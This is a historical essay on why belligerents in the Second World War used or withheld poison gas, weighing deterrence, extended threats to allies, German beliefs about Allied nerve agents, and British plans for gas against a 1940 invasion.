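Countries that could not retaliate in kind were not always attacked with gas. Germany conquered Poland, Norway, Yugoslavia and Greece without using gas, although none of them could have replied on a similar scale. Italy kept blistering agent near Benghazi in Libya, where British forces later captured it, but did not use gas on the Greek army that drove Italian forces back into Albania in the winter of 1940–1941.

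These cases weaken the rule less than they seem to. All four countries had British support at some point in the fighting, and Britain had gas. Germany also won those campaigns quickly with ordinary weapons, so gas would have gained it little. Even in Ethiopia, Italy fought for more than two months before the first reliable reports of gas. Greece is harder to explain this way, because Italy was losing there and gas might have helped. Fear of British retaliation may explain Italy's restraint, but the absence of gas attacks is not enough to establish that.

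The most disputed case is in Crimea. After the German victory on the Kerch peninsula in May 1942, some 13,000 Soviet soldiers and civilians took refuge in limestone quarries at Adzhimushkay. German troops sealed the exits, bombed and shelled the tunnels, and captured the last defenders on 30 October. Estimates of the number of survivors range from 48 to about 300, and some survivors said the Germans had used gas.

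German evidence suggests otherwise. General Franz Halder, chief of the army's general staff, wrote in his diary on 13 June 1942 about a proposal by General Hermann Ochsner, head of Germany's chemical troops, to drive partisans out of such hiding places with a non-lethal irritant. Ochsner did not get permission. The refusal doesn't rule out gas at Adzhimushkay, since local troops could have acted without permission or used smoke. The survivors could also have mistaken fumes from explosives in a closed tunnel for a gas attack.

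If the survivors were right, German troops used gas on soldiers whose government had plenty of its own, and restraint between Germany and the Soviet Union was incomplete. However, the people in the tunnels could not retaliate and had little chance of telling anyone who could. If Halder's entry describes what happened, the case is almost the reverse of the Japanese one, because German commanders refused to use even an irritant against people who were trapped. Either fear of Soviet or British retaliation or a general rule against gas would explain that refusal.

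### Killing prisoners with gas

Germany murdered millions of people, most of them Jews, in gas chambers and gas vans. Japan also killed prisoners with gas. Wakabayashi reports that Chi documented 39 cases of experiments in which about 3,000 prisoners died.

These murders are poor evidence about deterrence on the battlefield. The killers faced no enemy army, had complete control of their victims, and could have killed them by other means, as they often did. The German killings did not lead the Allies to use gas in battle. Different organisations were also in charge, mainly the SS in the German camps and the armed forces at the front.

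The murders rule out the explanation that Germany refrained from using gas in battle because its leaders could not bring themselves to kill people with it. Individual officers may still have disliked gas as a weapon of war.

### Other explanations for the pattern

Japan's use of gas supports the deterrence explanation. Its army used gas on China, which had none, and in the same years almost never used it on the United States and other enemies that had it. A general Japanese distaste for gas cannot explain that difference. But Italy and Japan are only two attackers, and their victims differed from stronger countries in ways other than lacking gas.

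Racial contempt probably made gas easier to order, and it may help explain why other governments did so little about its use. Italy was fighting a colonial war in Africa, and Japanese propaganda presented other Asians as inferior. But contempt does not explain the difference well on its own. Germany's leaders regarded Slavs as subhuman and let millions of Soviet prisoners starve or die of disease and exposure, yet Germany did not use gas in open battle against the Red Army, which, unlike Ethiopia's forces, could have replied with gas.

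Distance from witnesses explains less of the gas use. Foreign military observers and medical staff were in Ethiopia during the gas attacks, and European newspapers reported them widely. ICRC's *The cross in the crosshairs* uses the Red Cross's own photographs to document Italian bombing of the field hospitals where many of these witnesses worked. In China, an American reporter and foreign doctors described the effects of gas at Ichang. Italy and Japan tried to hide what they were doing, so they cared somewhat about their reputations, but exposure did not stop them when no observer was willing to punish them.

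The tactical usefulness of gas is much harder to separate from deterrence. A country too poor to make gas is usually too poor to make enough masks, so gas was safer to use and more effective against Ethiopian and Chinese troops than it would have been against Americans. In the model, masks lower T, the payoff for being the only side to use gas. If they lowered it below R, the payoff for mutual restraint, Japan had no reason to use gas on American troops, and American stocks were not needed to deter it.

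Japanese orders from late in the war count against that reading. Allied intelligence learned that Japanese headquarters had forbidden local commanders to start using gas, and had banned even certain smoke bombs without special orders, in case the British and Americans mistook them for gas. Smoke is still useful against an enemy with masks, and an army would give it up for that reason only if it badly wanted to avoid a gas war. The same analysts believed Japan wanted to avoid one because Allied bombers could drop gas on Japanese civilians, who had little protection, and Japan had no way to do the same to British or American cities.

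## Public threats to retaliate with gas, and threats made for allies

A stock of gas deters an enemy only if he believes its owner will use it. In 1942 and 1943 Churchill and Roosevelt tried to strengthen that belief with public warnings, mostly on behalf of allies. Strategists call it extended deterrence when a country threatens to retaliate for an attack on an ally as it would for an attack on itself.

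The British and American governments at first preferred to keep quiet. In 1940 and 1941 Churchill avoided public threats because he feared that Germany would take them as a sign that Britain meant to strike first, according to *The Rise of CB Weapons* (1971), a history by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). He also worried that talk of gas precautions on the BBC would give Germany an excuse. Soon after Pearl Harbor, Secretary of State Cordell Hull wanted the United States to announce that it would observe the Geneva Protocol. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, objected that this would look weak. He argued that fear of retaliation was the only deterrent and that the best policy was to "keep our mouths tight shut", according to American Heritage's *Why We Didn't Use Poison Gas in World War II* (1985).

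### The pledge to Stalin

In March 1942 the Soviet ambassador in London, Ivan Maisky, told Churchill of signs that Germany might use gas in its spring offensive. After consulting the Chiefs of Staff, Churchill secretly assured Stalin that Britain would treat gas used on Russia "exactly as if it was directed against ourselves", and would drop gas bombs on western Germany from the moment such an attack began. The letters are in *Correspondence with Winston S. Churchill and Clement R. Attlee* (Stalin and Churchill, 1942).

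Churchill asked whether he should also warn Germany publicly. He was in no hurry, because a warning might provoke a gas attack on British civilians and he wanted time to prepare their protection. Stalin wanted the warning by early May at the latest. He also asked Churchill to extend it to Finland, which was fighting alongside Germany, and offered to threaten Germany on Britain's behalf in return. Churchill agreed to name Finland, "though I do not see how we can get at them".

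Stalin had also asked for chemical supplies, and Churchill offered him at least 1,000 tons of mustard gas and 1,000 tons of bleaching powder. Stalin thanked him but asked instead for other chemicals, all useful for decontamination, so he evidently needed protection more urgently than he needed British gas.

### Four public warnings

Churchill's broadcast of 10 May was more cautious than his letter, which had promised Stalin retaliation from the first moment of a gas attack. In the broadcast, he said Britain would retaliate for "unprovoked" use of gas, and only "if we are satisfied" that Hitler had committed it (Churchill, 1942, *Prime Minister Winston Churchill's Broadcast Report on the War*). He also left Finland out of the public warning.

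He threatened gas attacks on "military objectives in Germany", but it is doubtful that this excluded towns. Earlier in the speech he had counted Lübeck and Rostock among the "important bases" that British bombers had dealt with, and had advised German civilians to leave any city with munitions work. The historian Moon, in *Pressing at the Limits*, quotes a version from an Allied staff paper in which the gas would fall on "the towns and cities of Germany". In February 1943 Churchill told his Chiefs of Staff that Britain would answer gas on the Russians by "drenching the German cities", according to War History Online's *Why Wasn't Poison Gas Used In WWII?*

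China soon asked the United States for a statement modelled on Churchill's. Its foreign minister, T. V. Soong, brought the State Department a telegram about Japanese gas shells and gas bombs in the eastern province of Chekiang. Welles told him that only the president could decide. According to Time, Roosevelt's evidence included reports from General Joseph Stilwell and an American mission in China, and transcripts of Chinese radio broadcasts. On 5 June he issued the warning printed in *Statement by President Roosevelt on June 5, 1942* (Roosevelt, 1942). Asked about gas in Europe, he said he had received reports but they were not yet authoritative (Evening Post, *Use of Poison Gas in Europe*, 1942).

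Roosevelt threatened to retaliate if Japan "persists" in using gas. His task was harder than Churchill's because he wanted Japan to stop something it was already doing. A single further attack would also show whether he was serious.

On 19 April 1943 Churchill telegraphed Stalin that he had heard a rumour from Spain of a German plan to use gas on the Soviet front, and offered to repeat his threat (Churchill Archives Centre (1943)). Stalin replied that he had heard the rumour too and supported repeating the threat, according to a second telegram at the Churchill Archives Centre. His reply was weak confirmation of the rumour, because both governments may have heard it from one source. Within days Churchill's office announced that reports were arriving from "several sources" and renewed the warning (Otago Daily Times, *Gas Warfare* (1943)).

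Roosevelt at first declined to add an American threat, which he thought would serve no useful purpose (Dunn (1943), in *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation, by the Adviser on Political Relations (Dunn)*). Less than six weeks later he changed his mind and issued the broadest warning of the four. In the same statement, he promised that the United States would "in no circumstances" use gas unless its enemies did so first (text in SIPRI). Churchill had made a similar promise in his broadcast.

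| Warning | Who was protected | What would trigger retaliation | What was threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churchill, 10 May 1942 | The Soviet Union | Unprovoked German use, once Britain was satisfied that it had happened | Gas on the largest possible scale against military objectives in Germany |
| Roosevelt, 5 June 1942 | China and the other Allies | Continued Japanese use | Retaliation in kind "in full measure", with no targets named |
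| British government, April 1943 | The Soviet Union | Any use by Germany or its satellites | Immediate gas attacks on munitions centres, ports and other military objectives throughout Germany |
| Roosevelt, 8 June 1943 | All the Allies | Any use by any Axis power | Immediate gas attacks on the same kinds of target throughout the country responsible |

None of these pledges covered the people Germany was murdering with gas. In September 1944 the Hebrew Committee of National Liberation, a small Jewish group in Washington, asked the American Joint Chiefs of Staff to threaten Germany with gas unless the killing of Jews stopped. Advisers to the Joint Chiefs thought Germany would continue the killing anyway, and the Allies would then have to start a gas war or back down. The Joint Chiefs replied only that the proposal was not a matter for them. Moon argues that the proposal would have failed even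 with stronger backing, because the warnings existed to hold a military coalition together and the Jews had no government or standing in it.

### The German replies

German radio was silent for a day after Churchill's broadcast. It then announced that Germany would keep its 1939 promise not to use gas unless the enemy used it first, the Otago Daily Times recalled. German spokesmen also called Churchill "mad with desperation" and accused him of inventing a German plan to cover his own. SIPRI reports that they threatened Britain with a "fearful revenge" and claimed German industry was much better equipped for it. A London newspaper reported that same month that German military commentators were hinting that Britain's phosphorus bombs would justify a reply with gas.

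Germany called the British statement of April 1943 provocative but reaffirmed its earlier promise. After Roosevelt's warning that June, Berlin radio denied any plan to use gas and said that the "Anglo-Saxons" always wanted an alibi for using forbidden weapons (Evening Post's *German Repudiation* (1943)).

Much of this was propaganda, but it was also the reaction Churchill had feared in 1941, when he thought a threat to retaliate might look like preparation for a first strike. So the promises not to strike first were useful. Each hostile exchange also publicly committed both governments to the same limit.

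### What the Allies could have carried out

When Roosevelt threatened Japan, the United States had very little gas. SIPRI puts the American stock of mustard gas in May 1942 at 1,250 short tons, and suggests doubling that to allow for other agents. German planners estimated that 25,000 tons of mustard gas would last about five months in a war of retaliation. At that rate, the whole American stock would have lasted about two weeks. American bombers also had no bases from which they could regularly reach Japan, so any early retaliation would have had to fall mainly on Japanese troops.

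Britain was better placed, though Churchill had complained bitterly about how slowly its stocks were growing (International Churchill Society (2022)). He told Stalin in March 1942 that he had an "immense store" of gas bombs, but British production of gas fell off that spring. Britain's bombers were a stronger part of the threat. By May, Churchill could claim that Britain was able to drop many times the tonnage of explosives on Germany that Germany could drop on Britain.

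Civilian protection also favoured Britain, which had distributed 38 million gas masks before the war. Germany had distributed only 28 million of its "people's gas masks" by the end of 1942. The Ministry of Information's *Home Intelligence Division Weekly Report No. 84* (1942), a secret survey of British morale, found general approval of Churchill's warning and little nervousness, and few people had started carrying their masks.

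The threats became easier to carry out over the next two years. The American army's Chemical Warfare Service received a billion dollars in 1942, though it had to make incendiaries and flamethrowers as well as gas. American Heritage puts wartime production of chemical agents at about 135,000 tons in the United States, 70,000 in Germany, 40,000 in Britain and 7,500 in Japan. In 1943–1944 the Royal Air Force enlarged its stock of gas bombs and drew up a list of German cities to attack if Germany used gas, according to *Holding Their Breath* (EuropeNow, 2024), the historian Richard Overy's review of Marion Girard Dorsey's book on Allied gas policy.

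The Americans still overstated their readiness. The day after Roosevelt's warning of June 1943, the Chemical Warfare Service announced that the country was ready to match any enemy (Papers Past's *Gas Warfare*). But according to Moon, preparations for immediate and massive retaliation were still behind schedule in the summer of 1944.

### Why a threat for an ally is harder to believe

Suppose Germany had used gas only on the Red Army. British cities would still have been free of gas, so in the earlier model Britain would still have been receiving R, or 3 points a month. Retaliating would have started an exchange and cut Britain's payoff to P, or 1. A country under gas attack gains by retaliating because it is already receiving S, or 0, but Britain would have lost 2 points a month. It would have had a reason to retaliate only if it valued helping the Soviet Union, or keeping its word, at more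 than that.

Britain might well have retaliated if Germany had gassed the Red Army, because breaking its public promise to do so would have badly damaged the alliance. Britain needed the Soviet Union to stay in the war, and Stalin was already angry that his allies had not opened a second front in western Europe. Moon sees the warnings partly as a way of easing such resentment in Moscow and Chungking, China's wartime capital.

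The Soviet Union could also retaliate for itself. According to SIPRI, Germany believed that Soviet factories were making at least 8,000 tons of chemical agents a month, so it had reason to expect gas at the front whatever Churchill did. His threat added the danger of gas attacks on German cities. China had no gas, so a gas attack on its troops would go unanswered unless the United States retaliated. Roosevelt's warning was therefore a purer case of extended deterrence than Churchill's, though it had weaker backing.

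### Retaliating on someone else's evidence

A government usually knows when its own troops have been gassed, although it may not know whether the enemy meant to do it. It has to rely on other people's reports of an attack on an ally. Dorsey argues, in Overy's summary, that the Allies could retaliate only if they had solid knowledge that an enemy was using gas as approved policy (EuropeNow). Britain would have had to get that knowledge from a front where the Soviet government controlled most of the information.

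The American file on China shows how difficult it could be to confirm reports of gas attacks. In the autumn of 1937 an American officer and two naval doctors visited a Nanking hospital to examine soldiers with reported mustard gas burns. They arrived ten days after the alleged attack, and the British doctor thought "it might have been scabies". When China reported gas at Ichang in October 1941, the American military attaché at first called the claims vague and unreliable. Officials accepted them only after a trusted American reporter had visited the front, more than two weeks later. The documents are in Wakabayashi.

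In May 1943 two members of Parliament asked Churchill to obtain proof from neutral observers before retaliating with gas. One of them, Richard Stokes, reminded him how many false reports of gas there had been in the previous war. Churchill answered that Britain would act only when convinced, but would not invite neutrals to help, and that he had "very good confidence" in Russian information (Hansard (1943)). He was placing a lot of trust in an ally that might have wanted Britain to use gas on Germany if the war in the east went badly. In June his deputy, Clement Attlee, refused to tell the Commons what evidence the government had of Axis plans (Hansard).

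Demanding better proof would have made a mistaken attack on Germany less likely, but would also have weakened the threat. If Britain was certain to retaliate once convinced, but the evidence would convince it after only half of real attacks, the chance of retaliation would be 50 per cent. That is below the 56 per cent needed in the model with the standard payoffs and a continuation probability of 0.9. Accepting weaker evidence would raise the chance of retaliation, but Britain might then start a gas war over a rumour. Churchill's phrase "if we are satisfied" sensibly left him free to decide later how much proof to demand, but it also gave Germany some reason to doubt him.

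### Was Germany planning to use gas?

Churchill's warnings could have prevented a German gas attack only if Germany might otherwise have made one, and reports from Russia suggested that it might. The Spectator's *Poison Gas* (1942) mentioned evidence that gas bombs were piling up behind the front, and a Soviet embassy official said in April 1943 that supplies of gas had recently reached the German armies there.

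The German evidence suggests otherwise. According to SIPRI, Germany avoided keeping chemical weapons outside its borders throughout the war, so that a commander in trouble could not use them without permission. It accepted that this might delay its own retaliation. If the army followed that policy in Russia, the reports of gas at the front were wrong. German factories also produced chemical agents at an average of only 10 to 12 per cent of capacity, and most German generals took little interest in the weapon.

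Gas had limited appeal for an army on the move, and the Germans were again advancing quickly in the summer of 1942. Five weeks after Churchill's broadcast, General Halder recorded that Ochsner had been refused permission to use even an irritant on partisans. The timing is consistent with the threat having influenced this decision, but the army may have been just as unwilling before the broadcast. SIPRI concludes that fear of retaliation became Germany's main reason for restraint only after Germany had lost control of the air. If so, the warning of May 1942 came before that fear was the main reason, and at most reinforced an existing reluctance.

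### Did Japan use less gas in China?

In July 1942, a month after Roosevelt's warning, the Chinese ambassador in London gave the Pacific War Council a detailed paper on Japanese gas attacks. Britain, the United States and the other governments represented there ignored it, according to Wakabayashi, who cites the Japanese scholar Takemae Eiji. The United States never retaliated, though Roosevelt said in March 1943 that he was checking reports from Chungking that Japan was using gas again, according to a newspaper story transcribed in *Poison gas (4-24-43)* (1943).

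American Heritage says that Roosevelt and his advisers blamed these scattered attacks on local commanders, and that they were right to do so. That explanation would have been wrong for the earlier years, because Imperial Headquarters itself ordered the use of mustard gas in 1939. Blaming local commanders also let Roosevelt, who did not want to use gas, leave his threat unfulfilled without admitting that Japan had defied it.

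The Chinese government had announced 876 gas attacks by November 1941, and in 1946 it calculated a total of 1,312 for the whole war. If it counted the same way both times, the figures suggest that attacks fell by about 40 per cent, from about 17 a month before the middle of November 1941 to about 10 a month afterwards. But that date is nearly seven months before Roosevelt's warning, so the comparison cannot isolate the warning's effect. Officials may also have counted differently in 1946, and the amount of fighting varied from year to year.

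Other evidence suggests that Japan was more concerned about gas attacks on itself than about American promises to China. Its ban on gas in Indochina came before either Allied leader's warning, and its conditional promise of early 1944 came some 20 months after Roosevelt's. According to SIPRI, the promise was apparently a response to a New York Times article about the growing chance that America would use gas first. That summer Japan withdrew its chemical weapons from forward areas, in case an irresponsible commander used them and provoked American retaliation. It also feared that if Germany started a gas war in Europe, the United States would respond by gassing Japan.

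## What Germany believed about Allied nerve agents

When Churchill and Roosevelt issued their warnings, neither knew that Germany was making nerve agents. Many German experts assumed that the Allies had them too, so Germany may have held back partly for fear of a weapon that its enemies did not have.

### Tabun and sarin

Tabun and sarin are nerve agents, which disrupt the signals from nerves to muscles, including the muscles used in breathing, and can kill within minutes. Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, discovered tabun on 23 December 1936 while looking for new pesticides. A spilled drop narrowed his pupils, restricted his breathing and gave him a headache. According to *Organophosphate Chemical Nerve Agents, Oxidative Stress, and NADPH Oxidase Inhibitors*, a 1935 decree required the company to report the discovery to the German War Office. Schrader's team found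 sarin in 1938.

Germany began making tabun in quantity at Dyhernfurth, near Breslau, in 1942. Concentration-camp prisoners were forced to make it and fill shells with it. Schmaltz (2017), in *Chemical Weapons Research on Soldiers and Concentration Camp Inmates in Nazi Germany*, writes that the prisoners had too little protection and suffered severe damage to their health.

By the end of the war Germany had made at least 12,000 tons of tabun, but only 60 tons of sarin and 3 tons of soman, according to *Simple Chemical and Cholinesterase Methods for the Detection of Nerve Agents*. Tabun was therefore the only one of these nerve agents Germany could have used on a large scale. When Hitler discussed tabun in May 1943, the factory had been running for less than a year and a half, so the stock must have been well below the final total.

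### The conference of 15 May 1943

Most of the evidence about that discussion comes from Otto Ambros, an IG Farben director who oversaw Germany's chemical weapons production. He described it after the war to the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, the American court that tried the company's managers.

By Ambros's account, the Armaments Ministry summoned him by telegram and he flew to Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, was there with representatives of the General Staff and the heads of several industrial committees. Gas came last on the agenda and took an hour. Ambros showed a table comparing the General Staff's requirements for each gas with production and stocks. Hitler was disappointed that Germany had met less than half of the requirement for most types. He asked, "What is the other side doing?"

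Ambros first said that countries with more of the raw materials for mustard gas could perhaps make more of it than Germany. Hitler accepted that countries with petroleum had this advantage, but said that Germany had a special gas, tabun, and "in this we have a monopoly". Ambros replied that he had good reason to think foreign countries knew of tabun, because it had appeared in print as early as 1902 and both tabun and sarin were in patents. He added that if Germany used these gases, other countries would very soon copy them and make far more.

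His answer contained a claim about what the Allies already knew and a prediction about what they could do once they had seen the gas in use. The prediction could have been right even if the Allies had never heard of tabun. But "very soon" was optimistic. Germany had needed more than five years to go from Schrader's discovery to mass production. The Allies would have had captured shells to study, but they would still have had to build the factories.

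The conference also discussed an army proposal to expand tabun production. The government planned to carry it out but dropped it a few months later. In August 1944 Speer called Ambros in again because advocates of gas warfare had renewed their suggestion. Ambros named them as the senior Nazis Robert Ley, Joseph Goebbels and Martin Bormann. He said that he gave Speer the same answer as before and that Speer agreed.

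### How far to trust Ambros

Ambros was a defendant, and the story helped him. The Nuernberg Military Tribunal convicted him over IG Farben's use of slave labour and sentenced him to eight years, but it also wrote in its judgment that he "may be credited with having participated in dissuading Hitler" from using gas. By Ambros's own account, however, Hitler hardly needed dissuading. Asked whether Hitler seemed to want to use gas, Ambros answered that Hitler did not, though people around him did. Ambros also testified that he had never spoken to Ley, Goebbels or Bormann, so he knew their views only at second hand.

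Few documents survive to check Ambros's account against. According to Schmaltz, the German armed forces and companies systematically destroyed their chemical-weapons records from the autumn of 1944, and officials gave orders orally to leave no written evidence. Speer described the conference in his memoirs, but he was also a convicted war criminal and had much the same reason to present himself as an opponent of gas. The shortfall Ambros described is easier to believe than the rest of his account, because it fits other sources' reports that German gas factories ran far below capacity, and because he gained nothing by inventing it.

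Frank Dinan, an American chemist, believes that Ambros lied to Hitler. HistoryNet's *Merciful Lie?* (2011) sets out his case. Dinan searched the chemical literature from 1896 to 1912 and found no mention of tabun. IG Farben had patented it, but the patent was secret, and Ambros must have known that because he sat on the company's board. Dinan thinks Speer brought Ambros to the meeting so that they could talk Hitler out of using tabun.

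A more ordinary explanation for the date of 1902 could be that Ambros had in mind a long article from 1903 on a close relative of tabun, and was a year out. A pharmacist named Adolph Schall made the compound at Rostock in 1898 (Petroianu, 2014, *Pharmacists Adolf Schall and Ernst Ratzlaff and the synthesis of tabun-like compounds*). Schall misidentified it, and his supervisor described it correctly in the 1903 article (Boczkowski, Popiel and colleagues, 2025, *History of Organophosphorus Compounds in the Context of Their Use*). Nobody seems to have noticed that the compound was poisonous.

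That does not explain why he cited a secret patent. But if Ambros had deliberately deceived Hitler to prevent a gas war, his trial was the obvious time to say so. Instead, he insisted that he had spoken objectively, as a technical expert. He seems more likely to have made an honest mistake, or an exaggeration that he half believed, than to have planned a lie.

### Why German experts feared Allied nerve agents

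Other Germans besides Ambros thought the Allies might have tabun. The Treaty of Versailles had shut down Germany's gas industry, and when the army took up gas warfare again under Hitler, its specialists reportedly thought they were at least fifteen years behind. Ochsner, the head of the chemical troops, said after the war that by 1937–1938 this apparent inferiority had convinced the German authorities that they had a vital interest in keeping gas out of any war. According to SIPRI, Germany was struggling in 1940 to build tabun and sarin factories in the mistaken belief that its enemies already had both agents.

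German experts then misread several clues as support for this belief. American publications stopped mentioning research on insecticides, and according to a story that SIPRI repeats, the Germans concluded that the Americans had discovered nerve agents. The Americans were in fact hiding DDT. German experts also found charcoal treated in an unfamiliar way in captured Allied gas masks. The Allies had treated it to protect against hydrogen cyanide, an old poison, but the Germans suspected a new class of gas.

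The Germans had better reason to worry about the Soviet Union, where the chemist A. Ye. Arbuzov had founded a school at Kazan that specialised in the same family of compounds. Their inference was premature but not foolish. Boczkowski and colleagues report that Martin Kabachnik, who had worked with Arbuzov, made sarin independently in 1944. British chemists, building on German research published in 1932, had found a weaker relative of the nerve agents by 1941. Neither country built a nerve-agent arsenal from this work during the war, but the work supports Ambros's broader point that foreign chemists could have discovered tabun.

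The American army did try to mislead Germany, but about a different gas. It judged nitrogen mustards weaker than ordinary mustard gas, but one factory still made about 100 tons of them in four months, "mainly to mislead German intelligence", according to *The Chemical Warfare Service*, the army's official history. The secrecy about DDT, which had nothing to do with gas, may have misled Germany more.

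The German government had no single belief about Allied nerve agents. The specialists who planned for gas warfare expected the Allies to have them. Hitler would have decided whether to use gas, and his remark in May 1943 shows that he thought the Allies had no nerve agents, at least until Ambros spoke.

### What the Allies had, and what they missed

Hitler was right about the monopoly, since the Allies had no nerve agents ready for use, but they had large amounts of mustard gas. American factories made about 87,000 short tons of it, more than six times the weight of all the tabun Germany produced. The American army also acquired more than 1.1 million chemical bombs, most of them holding 60 to 70 pounds of mustard gas, and about 113,000 aircraft spray tanks, according to *The Chemical Warfare Service*. Tabun is much more lethal than mustard gas, so weight is a poor guide to their relative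 killing power, but with this much gas and equipment the Allies could have kept up a gas war for a long time.

Allied intelligence often received reports of new German gases with astounding properties, but judged them unreliable. It got confirmation only in April 1945, when troops captured tabun weapons a few weeks before Germany surrendered. According to SIPRI, many Allied experts even then thought little of tabun until they learned of the work on sarin. During the war the U.S. War Department told its troops that German gases "do not differ materially from those available to the other Powers". Experts on both sides assumed that the enemy's arsenal was much like their own.

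Overestimating the Allies gave German officials an extra reason for caution. The Allies underestimated Germany and so had less reason to be cautious. When British planners considered in 1943 whether the Allies should start using gas, they did not know that Germany could reply with tabun.

The Allies made the opposite mistake about German intentions, and repeatedly expected gas attacks that never came. According to *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas but Hitler Was Afraid to Use It*, Churchill wrote his February 1943 note about "drenching the German cities" in response to a report that Germany might use gas in the Donets Basin. That December, as reports arrived that the V-1 flying bomb and V-2 rocket would soon be in use, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff told the Supreme Allied Commander in Europe to prepare for chemical and germ warheads, which Germany had decided not to develop. If Germany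 had attacked with gas, the kind of gas it used would still have badly surprised the Allies.

### Would Hitler have used tabun if he had been sure?

If fear of Allied nerve agents was restraining Germany, a single spy in an American arsenal could have ended that restraint by reporting that the Allies had none. Accurate intelligence would then have made a gas war more likely. Dinan thinks this was a real danger, and argues that the Allies could not have retaliated in kind if Hitler had used tabun. A year after the conference, according to HistoryNet, half a million Allied troops were crowded onto a narrow beachhead in Normandy.

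Germany would have been strongly tempted to use gas against an Allied landing. Ochsner later wrote that gas could have made whole stretches of the coast impassable. Rear-Admiral Sir Anthony Buzzard, who had served on the British planning committee of 1943, recalled that the committee had judged that gas would have been decisive if used against the Allies on the Normandy beaches.

But the Allies did not need nerve agents to retaliate. Their public warnings had made no exception for a new gas. If Germany used mustard gas or tabun on the beaches, the Allies planned to raid Germany twice within 48 hours, each time with 400 bombers carrying only gas (SIPRI takes this from a study of American policy). About 25 million Germans still had no gas mask in 1945. The German army was vulnerable too, because it relied increasingly on horses and had too few masks for them. Hermann Göring, the head of the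 air force, reportedly told his captors that this had been a strong reason for restraint.

Speer testified at Nuremberg that all sensible army people had rejected gas warfare as "utterly insane" because Allied air superiority would bring catastrophe on unprotected German cities. Ochsner also cited growing enemy air power in explaining why Germany had not used gas on partisans. Neither explanation requires Germany to have believed that the Allies had nerve agents. Both men were speaking after the defeat and may not have wanted to admit that this false belief had influenced them, but the Allies did have the air power they described.

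The model of repeated choices gives a rough idea of how much the error could have mattered. Suppose tabun would have won a decisive battle, so that using gas alone is worth 9 to Germany and mutual restraint is still worth 3. If Germany expects nerve agents in return, an exchange of gas might be worth −3, and Germany should hold back if it expects the war to last at least two months. If it learns that the Allies have only older gases, the exchange might be worth 1, and the war would have to last at least four months. Correct intelligence would have weakened deterrence, but in May 1943 Germany had little reason to think the war would be over by September. If it expected ten more months of war, it would have gained by striking only if an exchange was worth more than about 2.3, nearly as much as fighting without gas. That is hard to believe when Allied bombers were already reaching German cities.

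Ambros's own testimony contains the best evidence that the mistake was not decisive. Hitler told the conference that Germany had a monopoly, so he presumably believed it beforehand, yet he had not used tabun. He still did not use it after Ambros contradicted him, though Ambros may not have convinced him.

Germany was not ready for a gas war in May 1943 because it was short of most types of gas, which weakens this evidence. American planners later estimated that starting a gas war against Japan would take four times the stocks needed to retaliate. If German planners used a similar rule, the shortages in Ambros's table were reason enough to wait, whatever the Allies had. The belief might have mattered more in the summer of 1944, when Germany had more tabun and Ley, Goebbels and Bormann were pressing for its use. Proof of a monopoly would have helped their case, though it would not have protected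 German cities.

Germany never had a large stock of tabun and control of the air at the same time. SIPRI judged that Germany was better placed than the Allies to attack cities with gas until about the middle of 1943, but for much of that time the tabun plant at Dyhernfurth was only starting production. By the time the plant had made thousands of tons, Allied bombers could reach most of Germany.

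## Restraint by the side facing defeat: Britain in 1940 and Germany in 1945

In October 1940 Churchill asked why one of Britain's mustard gas factories was not working at full capacity. When he heard of difficulties, he told his officials to press on, because the Germans would certainly use gas "when they feel the pinch", according to The Herald, a Scottish newspaper that drew on once-secret British files. Axelrod's model gives some support to his forecast, since a government with little time left has less to fear from retaliation. Britain seemed close to that position in the summer of 1940, and Germany was in it by early 1945.

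### Why a losing side should be harder to deter

With the standard payoffs, retaliation deters only a country that expects the war to last at least two months. A country that expects the enemy to overrun it within a month gains from striking first and never suffers the retaliation.

The approach of defeat can also lower R, because the war is going badly without gas, and raise T, because gas might stop an invasion. With either change, the threat of retaliation deters only if the losing side expects a longer war, but that side now expects a short one.

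Gas might also decide whether the country survives. Suppose that a country facing invasion expects to fight on for ten more months if it survives this month. Those ten months are worth 30 points without gas and 10 if both sides use it. Assume also that being conquered is worth 0 and that using gas would make survival certain. Using gas is then worth 5 + 10, or 15. Holding back is worth 3 + 30s, where s is the chance of defeating the invasion without gas, so it is better only if s is at least 40 per cent. If being conquered is worth −30, s must be at least 70 per cent. A government that dreads conquest more therefore needs a better chance of winning without gas before it will hold back.

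These calculations treat a country as a single player with no future after the war. But most people survive a defeat, and those who expect to live under occupation may have reasons for restraint that their leader does not share.

### Dill's proposal of June 1940

Britain began 1940 with a policy of using gas only in retaliation. The War Office told officers in a February army manual, *The Tactical and Technical Employment of Chemical Weapons* (1940), that the government had no intention of using gas first. At a meeting in April, the army and air staffs warned that there might be "a change of heart" once the war became really grim.

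On 15 June 1940, the day after German troops entered Paris, Sir John Dill, the head of the army, proposed using gas on an invading force even if the Germans had not used it. Soldiers crowded together on the beaches in the confusion of a landing would be "a splendid target", and he thought that gas sprayed from aircraft would have a wider effect on them than high explosives. Aircraft could also spray it very quickly, which mattered because Britain might have little warning. This meant abandoning the Geneva Protocol, but Dill argued that Britain should not hesitate over methods when its existence was at stake. (The Herald quotes his memorandum at length, but wrongly says that the Dunkirk evacuation had ended only two days earlier.)

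His colleagues objected strongly. The Director of Home Defence thought that Britain would give up the moral advantage of keeping its pledges for "a minor tactical surprise", and that German retaliation would be very serious on such a crowded island. Major General Henderson, who worked for Dill, replied that some of them would begin to "wonder whether it really mattered which side won". The Director was partly arguing from deterrence, but Henderson's objection would have applied even if Germany had been unable to retaliate.

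Churchill took Dill's side. In a minute of 30 June to General Ismay, his military adviser, he asked how much gas Britain was making each month and said output should certainly increase. He thought there was no better place to use mustard gas than a beach where the Germans had landed. He also saw "no need to wait for the enemy to adopt such methods", because the Germans would adopt them whenever they thought it would help them.

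That last argument depends more on distrust than on a short future. In the model, a country whose enemy will use gas anyway does better by using it too, however long the war lasts. Churchill was arguing that Britain couldn't count on Germany to refrain from using gas, even if Britain did. The danger of invasion had made that problem more urgent.

General Alan Brooke, who took command of Britain's home defences in July, wrote after the war that he had fully intended to spray mustard gas on the beaches. He had no obvious reason to invent this, and the air force had made the necessary preparations.

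### The preparations and their limits

The Herald counts twelve squadrons assigned to gas attacks, most of them along the east coast. An Air Ministry list of October 1940, *Distribution of Gas Weapons in the United Kingdom*, shows how little spraying equipment they had. Five airfields for Lysanders, the army's light support aircraft, held 50 spray containers each, enough for a squadron of 12 aircraft to fly two sorties. Four of the airfields for medium bombers had enough for four sorties. The air force had some reserves but would get no more containers of these two sizes until new production began later that month. Ground crews could clean and refill used containers if German attacks on the airfields left them enough time.

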